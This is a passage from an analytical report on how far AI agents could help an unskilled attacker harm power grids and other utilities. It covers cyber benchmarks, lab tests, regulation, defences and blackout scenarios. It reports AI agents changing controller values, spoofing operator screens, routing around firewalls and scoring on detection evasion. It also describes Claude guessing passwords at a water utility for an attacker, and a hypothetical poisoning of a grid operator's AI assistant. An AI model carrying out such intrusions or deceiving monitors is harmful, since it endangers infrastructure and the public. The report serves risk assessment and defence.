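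Keppler and colleagues also write that accuracy was low on the live tasks with the most serious consequences, such as disabling a protection function, because agents kept trying to change read-only values. This presumably applies to weaker models or to runs with general tools, since GPT-5.1 with the specialised tools scored 98.1 percent on 21 tasks. At that rate, it failed an average of fewer than one task in every two runs through the whole set.

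A success in CritBench means less than a success in PLCBench. The simulated devices ran real protocol software, but no current flowed, and a breaker "opened" when a stored value changed. PLCBench would count that only as changing a value that the process uses. However, a controller keeps pulling a tank's water level back towards normal, while an open breaker normally stays open until a person or an automatic device closes it. A successful command may therefore be more likely to have a lasting physical effect in a substation than in a chemical plant. Opening breakers is the part of CritBench most relevant to level 3 harm, a local outage lasting hours, but the benchmark doesn't test how many customers would lose power or how quickly staff could restore it.

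### From the edge of the network to the machinery

The agents in PLCBench and CritBench started out connected to the equipment, but an intruder at a utility would usually have to reach it from the office network. AISI's cyber range "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that includes both reaching the equipment and attacking it.

No model could finish Cooling Tower in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections and never reached the industrial part, so AISI warned against concluding from its failure that industrial systems were still too difficult for AI. GPT-5.5 got stuck on the IT sections too, according to The Decoder.

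AISI reported that by May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could complete the industrial steps once it got through the IT sections. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. AISI describes its two ranges at the time as small, undefended networks in which the model already has initial access. It did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. Cooling Tower therefore shows only that one agent can get through IT and industrial systems in sequence when nobody is monitoring the network.

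Booz Allen's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, had far more real equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a model factory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network was divided into zones, like a working factory's. The testers gave the AI models the network's address ranges but no engineering documents or advice about OT.

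Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set, though not on every attempt. In one run, for example, a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models reached the control network from a compromise at the perimeter in just over 16 minutes, but that time comes from a single run and may not be typical.

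How the models dealt with obstacles is probably more informative than their speed. One model tried to alter what the factory's operators saw on their screens, noticed that nothing had changed, worked out that it had edited the wrong version, and tried again successfully. It also found a gateway computer already connected to fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Taking over that computer could have let it command all those controllers while the operators saw false readings. A beginner would most likely have given up after the first failed edit, or not realised that it had failed.

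Another model found a protective relay, identified it as important for safety and devised a possible way to interfere with it. This is the result most relevant to the grid, since substations depend on such relays. Pogorelec describes a path that could have given the model control "under the right conditions", but does not report that the model took over the relay.

Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. The models mostly relied on default passwords and commands that the devices were built to accept. According to Pogorelec, skilled engineers could have done the same, but it would have taken several specialists days of work.

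The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened. The people supervising this last step understood the equipment, so they may have stopped some mistaken commands that a teenager would have let through. Booz Allen also has an interest in the outcome beyond the defensive product it sells. ExecutiveBiz reports that the company wants enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they are ready for AI-enabled attacks, and such deadlines would presumably bring it customers.

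### Attack plans and attacks

The Frenos study was the largest of the tests, but it did not involve attacking anything. Sabin reports that it included nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which required a complete plan for an attack on an industrial system. Three of the ten models produced attack plans in about 90 percent of attempts. The strongest American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent of attempts, and the strongest foreign open-weight model in 36.2 percent.

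Surprisingly, three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts, worse than the best open-weight model. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because each of the ten models tested would have had about 250 attempts if Frenos divided them evenly. Refusals could explain it, or the three models may have been strong in general but weak at this kind of work. Outsiders cannot check because Frenos did not name any of the ten models.

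An attacker can't know whether a plan will work until they try it. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions to keep the process in the harmful state for long enough. The model used many of those actions to find out how to communicate with the PLC and what its stored values did. A plan written in advance could have included this information only if someone had supplied it. Frenos gave the models information about the target, which a teenager would first have to obtain.

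A beginner also has trouble telling a good plan from a bad one. A model that succeeds 36 percent of the time produces roughly one sound plan in three, and an industrial engineer could pick it out. A teenager would have to try all three, and the two bad ones might alert the utility. This matters much less with a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time. The same problem applies to other tests of AI as an adviser. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covered one in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacks on PLCs.

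The models may still be more capable than these plans suggest. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple harness and that a better one "could have given these AI models more of an edge". An agent that can test and revise its plan is more dangerous than one that can't, because it can recover from its mistakes, as the Booz Allen models did.

### How close the tests come to a live utility

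Each test reproduces a different part of an attack on a utility.

| Test | Where the model starts | Equipment | Defences | Furthest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCBench | Connected to one PLC, with a description of the process | Real PLCs, simulated processes | Automatic control and some protection logic, no operators | Simulated process in a harmful state for 30 seconds |
| CritBench | Connected to simulated devices, or given files and recordings | Simulated substation devices | None that respond | Changed values that stand for breakers and relay settings |
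| Cooling Tower | Inside a small network | Simulated | None | Completed attack on a simulated control system |
| Booz Allen | At the edge of a factory network | Real IT and OT devices | Firewalls, separate zones and security software | Moved a robotic arm |
| Frenos | Given information about a target | None | None | A written plan |

Booz Allen's laboratory is the closest to a real company's network, and PLCBench gives the best measurement of what happens after an agent reaches a controller. CritBench is the only test about electricity, but it has the least realistic equipment of all the tests except Frenos, which had none. Multiplying the success rates from different tests would not give the chance of a complete attack, because the rates come from different models and an agent that has taken over an operator's computer on the way in will know more about the plant than the PLCBench agents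 did.

The tests give the agent little reason to avoid detection. Paul Shaver, head of operational technology at the security company Armadin, told Sabin that agents can already explore networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. That may be true of careful exploration, but Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 percent on evading detection, which suggests that agents cannot reliably avoid being noticed. Trial and error on a controller is also harder to hide than exploration, because people nearby may notice the machinery behaving strangely.

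The tests also leave out how utility staff would respond, such as by switching equipment to manual control. The 30 seconds in PLCBench indicate control over the process, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether they would cause damage. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to expect that a good agent could cause level 2 harm without expert guidance if a device is reachable and poorly protected. The evidence for level 3 is much weaker, since an attacker would have to open enough breakers to cut off thousands of customers and then keep staff from closing them for hours, which none of these tests required an agent to do.

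In one documented case, an attacker used AI to try to reach a live utility's industrial equipment and failed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government organisations, including Monterrey's water utility, using Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal and did not know at first that the utility's network was connected to industrial equipment. Claude found the gateway to that equipment and identified it as a valuable target. When the attacker told it to break in, Claude tried to guess passwords, but the utility had chosen decent ones and the guesses failed. Dragos, which investigated, found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything behind the gateway.

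## How well electricity companies are protected

Some electricity companies protect their equipment much better than others. A North American company that runs high-voltage lines has to meet security standards and usually pays people to watch its networks day and night. A small town's distribution utility may have one person doing all its IT work and no federal security standard to meet. A teenager with an AI agent would presumably have a better chance against the small utility. But an attack there can cut off only that utility's own customers, so its weak defences mostly allow level 2 harm or a small level 3 outage.

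### Six barriers

If a utility has separated its office network from its OT, an agent that has taken over the office side has to find a connection between the two, and many networks have one that engineers added and later forgot. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat and power plant came in over a private mobile network, and one of Booz Allen's models found a gateway computer that could already reach fourteen industrial devices. Agents are good at the tedious work of looking for such connections. A one-way gateway is harder to get past because the hardware can't carry a command back to the equipment. It suits a plant that only reports data, but a control centre that opens breakers remotely needs traffic in both directions.

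Engineers and equipment manufacturers often have good reasons to log in remotely. A careful utility makes them pass through one guarded computer, requires a second proof of identity besides the password, opens the connection only while someone is working, and records the session. These controls stop most attackers who have guessed or stolen a password. They fail when a contractor installs a modem without telling the security staff or leaves a factory password in place, as on the Polish wind and solar farms. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, half of the incidents at industrial organisations had begun with unauthorised access from outside. Only 13 percent of the organisations had fully introduced advanced controls such as session recording. Controls on remote access probably matter most against a beginner, because devices open to the internet are the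 easiest targets to find. They can also be inexpensive, since decent passwords were enough to stop Claude at Monterrey's water utility.

Monitoring gives staff a chance to stop an attack, though it doesn't block anything itself. It works well in OT, where the same machines exchange much the same messages all day and an unfamiliar computer stands out. GPT-6 Astra got a middling score on evading detection in Irregular's tests, so a watchful utility would probably often notice an agent. But someone has to read the alerts. If the only IT worker leaves at 5 p.m. and returns at 8 a.m., an agent has 15 hours, which is about the median time GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take over AISI's Zero Energy network.

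Every site also has its own configuration, which an intruder has to learn from documents or by experiment. AI has probably weakened this barrier more than the others.

Protective relays and safety systems work independently of the operators' screens, but they are better at preventing equipment damage than outages, so an intruder who only wants to cause an outage may not need to defeat them. They can also fail if someone reprograms them over the network. In 2017, attackers got malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows it. The attackers then made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. The US government tied the attackers to a Russian state research institute.

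The last defence is staff who can go to a substation and operate the equipment by hand. Hackers can't disable this defence remotely, but a crew can be in only one place at a time. Many solar farms and battery sites have no staff on site, so a crew may have to drive for an hour to correct even a fault that takes a minute to fix.

Six barriers would give a lot of protection if the gaps in them were unrelated, but a company that is weak in one is probably more likely to be weak in the others. Suppose that 80 percent of companies have good remote access controls, 80 percent have good separation and 80 percent have good monitoring. If the gaps were unrelated, fewer than 1 percent of companies would lack all three. If the same companies lacked all three, the figure would be 20 percent. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because a shortage of money and staff tends to weaken every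 barrier at once.

### What the law requires

NERC writes mandatory security standards for the North American grid, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the standards since 2013, writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they apply to the "wholesale power grid". This includes interstate transmission lines, larger power plants and especially the control centres that run them. Within it, the standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes.

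Companies grade these systems by the harm their loss could cause. Control centres that run large parts of the grid are high impact. Systems at 500-kilovolt substations are medium impact, as are systems that could shut down 1,500 megawatts or more of generation at a single power plant. All other covered systems are low impact.

High- and medium-impact systems must meet most of the standards, which require guarded network boundaries, background checks, staff training and recovery plans. For many of these systems, companies must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a patch or write a plan to reduce the risk without it. A company that follows the rules can therefore leave a known flaw open for 70 days, or much longer if it has a plan. A newer standard also requires monitoring inside the control networks of high-impact and many medium-impact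 systems, but the first compliance deadline is in 2028.

Owners of low-impact sites have much lighter duties, such as limiting network access and planning for incidents. Since April 2026 they have also had to control how vendors log in remotely. Grading sites by impact concentrates spending on those where a single failure would do the most harm, but it works less well against someone who attacks many low-impact sites at once.

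NERC's standards leave out most local distribution, and most solar, wind and battery plants under about 75 megawatts. State regulators can set rules for distribution companies, and some do. The standards also exempt most of a utility's email and business computers, even at the largest companies, because losing them does not affect the grid within 15 minutes. The standards therefore do little to prevent level 1 harm.

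The European Union's NIS2 directive covers much of what NERC leaves out. It applies to companies in important sectors, including electricity distributors, producers and storage operators, generally if they have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets. They must manage risks across their networks, including office networks, and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Fines for the most important companies can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

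NIS2 is broader than NERC's standards but less specific. It requires "appropriate" measures, whereas NERC sets deadlines in days. Most EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law. The directive can also exclude a small independent company that owns one solar farm, because coverage depends mainly on company size.

### Large and small operators

The table describes typical companies, and there are many exceptions.

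| | Large transmission operator | Small distribution utility | Solar or battery owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's security standards | Apply, often at high or medium impact | Usually don't apply | Usually don't apply below about 75 megawatts |
| Staff | Security team, and a control room staffed day and night | Sometimes one person for all IT | Often nobody on site, with contractors logging in remotely |
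| Main weakness | Old equipment that engineers can rarely stop | Too little money, monitoring and training | Devices open to the internet, sometimes with factory passwords |
| Largest likely harm from one company | Level 3, possibly level 4 | Level 3, at the small end | Level 2 |

*Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports an industry estimate that 97 percent of American water, electricity and gas utilities have less than $100 million in annual revenue. Most of these small utilities cannot afford the security tools they need, according to the specialists Greig cites. But Fitzsimmons of the Department of Energy told McDonnell that small rural utilities supply some of the country's key military bases.

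The security of water systems is better documented than that of small electricity companies. The EPA, the federal agency that regulates drinking water, identified security weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025. Corman (2026) told a US House committee in May about pump controllers whose software is difficult to patch and workers with minimal security training. By October, according to Greig, hackers had breached more than 100 American water utilities. Small electricity companies have similar budgets and some similar equipment, so their security is probably similar, but nobody has published a comparable count for them.

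The best figure on exposed electrical equipment comes from the security company Forescout, which in 2025 found about 35,000 solar devices whose management pages anyone could reach from the internet, roughly three-quarters of them in Europe. Many such devices are small, and a reachable device is not necessarily easy to take over. An attacker who stopped one would usually cause level 2 harm at most. But a teenager who did not care which electrical equipment they disrupted could quickly find a device to target.

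### Does obscurity still protect equipment?

The specialists who say that "security through obscurity" is over are right about knowledge of a product, such as which protocol a controller uses and what its commands mean, but only partly right about knowledge of a site, such as which breaker supplies the hospital.

Attackers' unfamiliarity with the equipment used to help protect electricity companies, but AI models have removed much of that protection. In PLCBench, unfamiliar controllers stopped many runs by the weaker models but few by GPT-5.5, the best model tested, and stronger models have appeared since.

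Knowledge about a site is harder for an outsider to get, even with a good model. But the utility keeps this information in its own drawings, configuration files and operator screens. The CritBench results suggest that once an intruder reaches the computer that holds these files, a model can probably explain much of what they mean, leaving the site with little protection from its obscurity.

Obscurity now delays an attacker by perhaps hours, where it used to delay one by months. The delay still helps a utility that monitors its network, because an AI agent that has to explore and experiment gives staff more chances to notice it, but it does little for a utility without monitoring. The utilities that have relied most on obscurity are probably small ones without monitoring, so they lose the most.

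### What defenders gain from AI, and why fixes take so long

Rare equipment used to be a problem for defenders too. Wieczorek told Alspach that security companies found it hard to develop products for a control system with only a dozen copies in the world, but that defenders can now use AI agents to customise protections for those twelve. Defenders can also give the model the wiring diagrams on the first day, which attackers can't.

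AI can also find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos for this purpose. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, reports $100 million in credits for more than 150 companies and the US government. Industrial suppliers felt neglected at first, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (May 2026). Dragos, which has joined the project, points out that developers have built and tested most AI tools for finding flaws on IT systems, while industrial software stays in service much longer.

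After a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". In power plants and substations, the delay in fixing flaws comes mostly from the machinery. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and infrastructure security, lists limited time for testing among operators' constraints.

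Engineers often have to restart a controller to update it, which may mean stopping the turbine it runs. They would rather wait for planned maintenance, since a faulty update could itself cause an outage. If maintenance comes once a year, a flaw discovered at a random time stays unfixed for six months on average. Even if AI finds ten times as many flaws, engineers still have the same few days a year to fix them. Experts told Alspach that an attacker can use AI to study a new patch for clues about the flaw it repairs, so publishing the patch may increase the danger to everyone who can't install it yet.

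While they wait for a patch, utilities can reduce the risk by blocking access to the flaw, for example with a firewall rule or by turning off remote access. AI could help a small utility decide which of these measures to take first. Such measures might also be enough to stop a teenager, because most of the intrusions described so far relied on open connections and weak passwords. Changing a factory password usually takes minutes and doesn't require stopping any machinery. The long wait for patches matters more against an attacker who has already got past these simple defences, or whose model can find new flaws by itself.

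Utilities that use AI also give attackers a new target. In a hypothetical example from Thapa and colleagues, a grid operator's AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and an employee under time pressure follows the advice. NERC's CIP standards might not cover such an assistant. Alrich argues that they don't apply to a model which only advises an authorised person, because it has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. He sees little danger in this unless staff follow the advice blindly, as the employee in the example does.

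### The responses of 2026

President Trump's emergency order of 26 August is the most forceful American response and probably the least relevant to a teenager. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), bars companies from buying, importing or installing certain foreign-made grid equipment. The ban applies if the energy secretary decides that the equipment, or its software or remote access, involves a supplier tied to a hostile government and poses an undue risk. Martin (2026) counts 24 countries whose suppliers the order could affect in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, a law firm's summary, but only China supplies the industry with a wide range of equipment.

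The energy secretary can also order owners to isolate, monitor or replace existing equipment, but must first consider whether secure replacements exist. The implementing rules are due by 24 December. Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* that manufacturers want more clarity about software, whose country of origin can be hard to establish. The order provides no money for utilities.

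The order mainly responds to the fear that a foreign government has built secret access into equipment. A teenager would not have that access and would look for an exposed device or a weak password, which can occur on equipment from any country. The order could still help if the secretary made owners close off remote access to devices such as solar inverters. But the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, points out that the order excludes local distribution. The association also notes that Trump issued a similar order in his first term, and that President Biden revoked the resulting ban on some Chinese equipment.

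Five days after the order, the White House started a programme for small utilities, but it covers only water. Project Watershed 250 gives Texas water systems free help for six months. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CyberScoop and others at the launch that companies would test the utilities' defences, strengthen their systems and supply AI tools. *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water* (Coker, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google and Dragos among the companies. According to *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026), the White House had been developing similar efforts for other sectors for months. In September, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House intended to go ahead with the expansion. Until it does, electricity companies can benefit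 only from any lessons the water pilot produces.

An earlier order, from 2 June, does include them. S&P Global reports that the order set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and the leading AI companies to work together on patching flaws. It also directed federal agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. However, CISA, the US cyber security agency that would normally coordinate such work, has lost much of its capacity. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had slashed the agency's budget and staff and proposed further cuts.

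Anthropic announced its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October, starting with power grids, water systems and transport. The program supplies AI models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. Its partners include Dragos, Nozomi, Booz Allen and Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). Working through such companies makes sense because fixing a flaw in one manufacturer's product can protect hundreds of utilities once they install the update. But Anthropic is beginning with a small group of providers to learn what works, and it concedes that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

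The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, which Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute announced on 20 October, is the programme that reaches small electricity companies most directly. It offers up to 500 utilities free monitoring tools, help with installing them and staff training, with no time limit. Electricity, gas and water utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply. Including training is sensible because a monitoring tool is of little use if nobody at the utility understands its alerts.

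Accenture puts the initial funding and services at about $10 million, or $20,000 for each of the 500 utilities. That might pay for a useful start, but not for someone to watch the network at night. Even if electricity companies took every place, the foundation would reach only about 15 percent of the 3,300 utilities that Knake counted. The founders also have a commercial interest in the programme. Alspach (2026) reported in *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal* that Accenture agreed in June to buy a majority stake in Dragos, whose tools the utilities will receive. This is no reason for a utility with one IT worker to turn down free help, but most of the utilities that need it will not get one of the first 500 places.

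## Could one intruder cause a large blackout?

A teenager who shut down one power plant or substation would almost certainly not black out a region, because operators run the grid so that it keeps working if any single large site fails. A level 4 blackout, which leaves a whole region without power for days, would require attacking many sites at nearly the same time and then keeping staff from restoring power. Attacking many sites at once is easier than it used to be, because one person can now run many AI agents simultaneously. Online platforms that control hundreds of batteries or solar panels could make it easier still. The difficulty of keeping staff from restoring power has changed much less.

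### Why losing one site seldom spreads

Power plants often break down without warning, and customers rarely notice. Operators keep reserves to replace the lost power, mainly generators that run below full output and batteries that respond within about a second. They also follow the "N-1" rule, which requires a grid of N components to keep working when any one fails. If a busy line disconnects, its power shifts at once to other lines, so operators leave those lines enough room to carry it.

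Britain's grid has to survive the sudden loss of 1,320 megawatts without its frequency leaving the legal range, and about 1,800 megawatts in rarer cases, according to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*. A 50-megawatt solar farm is less than 4 percent of the lower figure, so an attacker would have to stop 27 such farms within seconds to exceed it. Larger grids can absorb more. The saboteurs near Cologne removed 4,200 megawatts without causing a general blackout because Germany shares its reserves with most of continental Europe.

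If a loss exceeds the reserves, the frequency keeps falling until automatic load shedding begins, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers to reduce demand to match the remaining supply. British relays start doing this at 48.8 hertz; the normal frequency is 50. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line, and a wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators stopped, removing nearly 1,900 megawatts of supply. The relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, all of whom had power again within an hour.

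After a total blackout, recovery takes longer because most power plants need electricity from the grid to start. Operators begin with the few plants that can start by themselves, connect nearby lines and customers to them, and gradually join these small networks. Crews go out to close breakers that operators can't control remotely.

In its 2019 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO warned that a coordinated attack on sites far apart could be harder to respond to than a local one. It also found that regulators had not considered such an attack when they decided which companies must meet the full security standards.

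### How Spain and Portugal lost power

Cascading blackouts usually happen only when several things go wrong together. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The blackout was an accident that began with high voltage rather than a shortage of power.

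Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure in a line. Too much damages equipment, so relays disconnect generators when it rises too far. Some of the Spanish generators had been helping to hold the voltage down. As they disconnected, the voltage rose further and relays disconnected more generators.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
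| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses add up to 2,010 megawatts, about 8 percent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain later lost, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of supply, and disconnecting customers from a grid with too much voltage tends to raise the voltage further.

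ENTSO-E found no single cause for the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Many wind and solar plants could not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did not give the support the rules required. Many plants had protection settings that were unsuited to the grid. Staff had to manually switch on some of the equipment that lowers voltage, and only 58 percent of its capacity was connected when the trouble began. The rest of Europe was unaffected, apart from a small area of France near the border. Power was back in Portugal in 12 hours and in Spain in 16.

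An attacker who disconnected the first 355 megawatts on an ordinary day would probably have achieved little, since a grid of that size must survive such losses fairly often. On 28 April the same loss occurred when the grid had several hidden weaknesses, and 49 experts needed until the following March to publish a full account of how those weaknesses combined. An attacker would have to know about such weaknesses in advance or be very lucky. One might get lucky if many people try on many different days, but collapses of this size have been rare even though power plants fail constantly.

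Investigators could also struggle to identify an attack that succeeded through such luck, because they might have little evidence. Rafael Narezzi, chief executive of the security company Centrii, told Help Net Security that the owners of the plants that tripped first in the accident had no recordings to give investigators.

### What $100 billion of damage would take

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which hackers destabilise parts of the American grid and leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. without power. The estimated cost was $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. Insurers use such scenarios to work out how much they might have to pay, so Lloyd's assumed that the attack succeeded and focused on the losses. Knake called the scenario plausible in his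 Council on Foreign Relations memorandum and mentioned another in which disrupting just nine transformers causes widespread outages.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, works backwards from the damage to what an attacker would have to do. It estimates that a cyberattack costing $100 billion would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude, or about ten thousand times, more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 attack in Ukraine gives much the same answer:

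- 100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days
- 225,000 customers × 6 hours = 56,250 customer-days
- 700 million ÷ 56,250 ≈ 12,400

The comparison is rough. A customer is often a household of two or three people, so counting people instead of customers would narrow the gap. But six hours was the longest anyone waited, and using a shorter average wait would widen it.

GovAI examined two ways an attacker could cause $100 billion in losses. The attacker could physically damage critical grid equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and sustain it. GovAI concludes that the main obstacle in both cases is organising many kinds of expertise against dozens or even hundreds of targets, rather than any one narrow technical step. A model with one particular skill therefore wouldn't be enough for a teenager to carry out such an attack. Developers also can't rule out the attack by showing that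 their model lacks that skill.

The cost estimate works out at about $143 per person per day. A separate estimate by Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group, summarised in Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*, comes to about $390 per customer per day, or around $170 per person. The real blackout of 2003 cost much less, between $20 and $50 per person per day in 2003 prices, on Knake's figures. Longer blackouts may well cost more per day as food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel, but the 2003 figures suggest that $100 billion of damage might take an even larger blackout than GovAI expects.

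GovAI considers attacks costing $10 billion "qualitatively easier" than those costing $100 billion, and its two routes to the larger figure suggest why. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion equals 70 million person-days without power, such as 35 million people for two days. The 2003 blackout was nearly three times as large, and it was an accident that nobody tried to prolong. An attacker aiming for $10 billion might only need to start a cascade and let repairs proceed normally. To reach $100 billion, the attacker would have to keep thousands of repair workers from restoring power for a week or destroy equipment that they cannot quickly replace.

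Causing $10 billion of damage would still take more than a thousand times the disruption of the Ukrainian attack. The collapse in Spain and Portugal also caused less than 70 million person-days of disruption. About 55 million people live in the affected area, and even if all of them had been without power until the end of the restoration, the total would have been about 35 million person-days.

GovAI does not recommend that AI companies adopt costly safeguards specifically for the $100 billion scenario. A model that let unskilled people do that much damage to the grid would probably be even more dangerous in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside wartime. GovAI thinks $10 billion in damage may be a more useful threshold for requiring extra precautions.

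### Fifty intrusions at once

An attacker who targets many companies at once has to get into each one and stay hidden until the chosen moment. If each of 50 intrusions has an independent 95 percent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all 50 stay hidden is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. The chance is 63 percent for nine intrusions, as in the transformer scenario, and about one in 28,000 for 200.

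An attacker who needs 50 footholds could prepare 60 and still succeed after losing a few. The greater danger to the attacker is that the first company to find an intruder will warn the others, which will then search their own networks. The 95 percent figure is also generous for a utility that monitors its equipment, given GPT-6 Astra's middling score on evading detection in Irregular's tests.

AI agents weaken this argument because they can work in parallel, as Hendrycks and colleagues predicted, so one person no longer needs a team for each target. They are also getting cheaper. The median price of taking over AISI's simulated company network was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 with the previous model. At $168 each, 50 networks would cost $8,400. That is eight times the teenager's budget, but money may not be an obstacle for long if the price keeps falling.

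Detection is also not independent from one company to the next, because many utilities buy monitoring from the same few suppliers. A product that misses an agent at one company will probably miss it at others. If every company had identical monitoring that caught the agent either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of all 50 intrusions staying hidden would be 95 percent, the same as for one. The real figure would be between 8 and 95 percent. But 50 copies of one agent are also likely to leave similar traces, so a company that recognises them can tell the other 49 what to look for.

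An attacker running 50 agents would still have to coordinate the attack by choosing sites whose loss the rest of the grid could not make up, keeping access to all of them, and acting when reserves were low. Some equipment will also fail to respond as planned. GPT-5.5 achieved its goal in 79 percent of PLCBench runs, so an attacker targeting 50 similar devices should expect about ten failures. An agent might also help choose the sites, but PLCBench, CritBench and Booz Allen's laboratory did not test that.

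Hackers have already reached many small sites in a single campaign, against American water systems. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, cites an argument by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that AI makes such systems more attractive targets because attacking scattered sites used to take a lot of work. But a town's water system can fail on its own, whereas a grid collapses only if many failures occur within seconds or minutes of one another.

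Some experts doubt that anyone would try. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicts that a major cyberattack will hit a few specific targets or one industry because "it makes no sense to burn the resources" on everything. This argument gets weaker as attacks require fewer resources. Johansmeyer (2025), in an academic article on cyberattacks and civil unrest, writes that a lot must go wrong for an attack on the energy grid to achieve even partial success. Johansmeyer thinks existing defences have largely held but must keep adapting, and that fear of such attacks may draw resources away from more pressing problems. The record so far supports that view, although most of it predates attackers' access to capable AI agents.

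### What the risk models estimate

To build their models, Murray and colleagues estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They then estimate how AI changes each number. They assign sabotage of infrastructure to OC4, RAND's second-highest tier. Both of their infrastructure models concern an attack on one facility, so they are mainly evidence about levels 2 and 3.

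In the models, a larger share of attackers target large facilities as AI improves, but successful attacks increase more at small ones. AI seems to make attackers more ambitious without helping them as much against the best-defended targets.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced these infrastructure estimates by playing five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. For ransomware attacks against small businesses, nine human experts expected AI to increase risk much more than the simulated specialists did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the same bias applies to infrastructure, these estimates understate how much AI increases the risk.

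They are also out of date. For large facilities, the simulated specialists reasoned that the AI of 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated attacks on software, but AI now can. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### Batteries, solar panels and data centres

An attacker needs far fewer separate intrusions if one login controls many devices. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that spreading small generators and batteries over a wide area should, in principle, make a grid harder to black out, because an attacker has to disrupt more of them. This holds only if the attacker has to break into the devices one by one.

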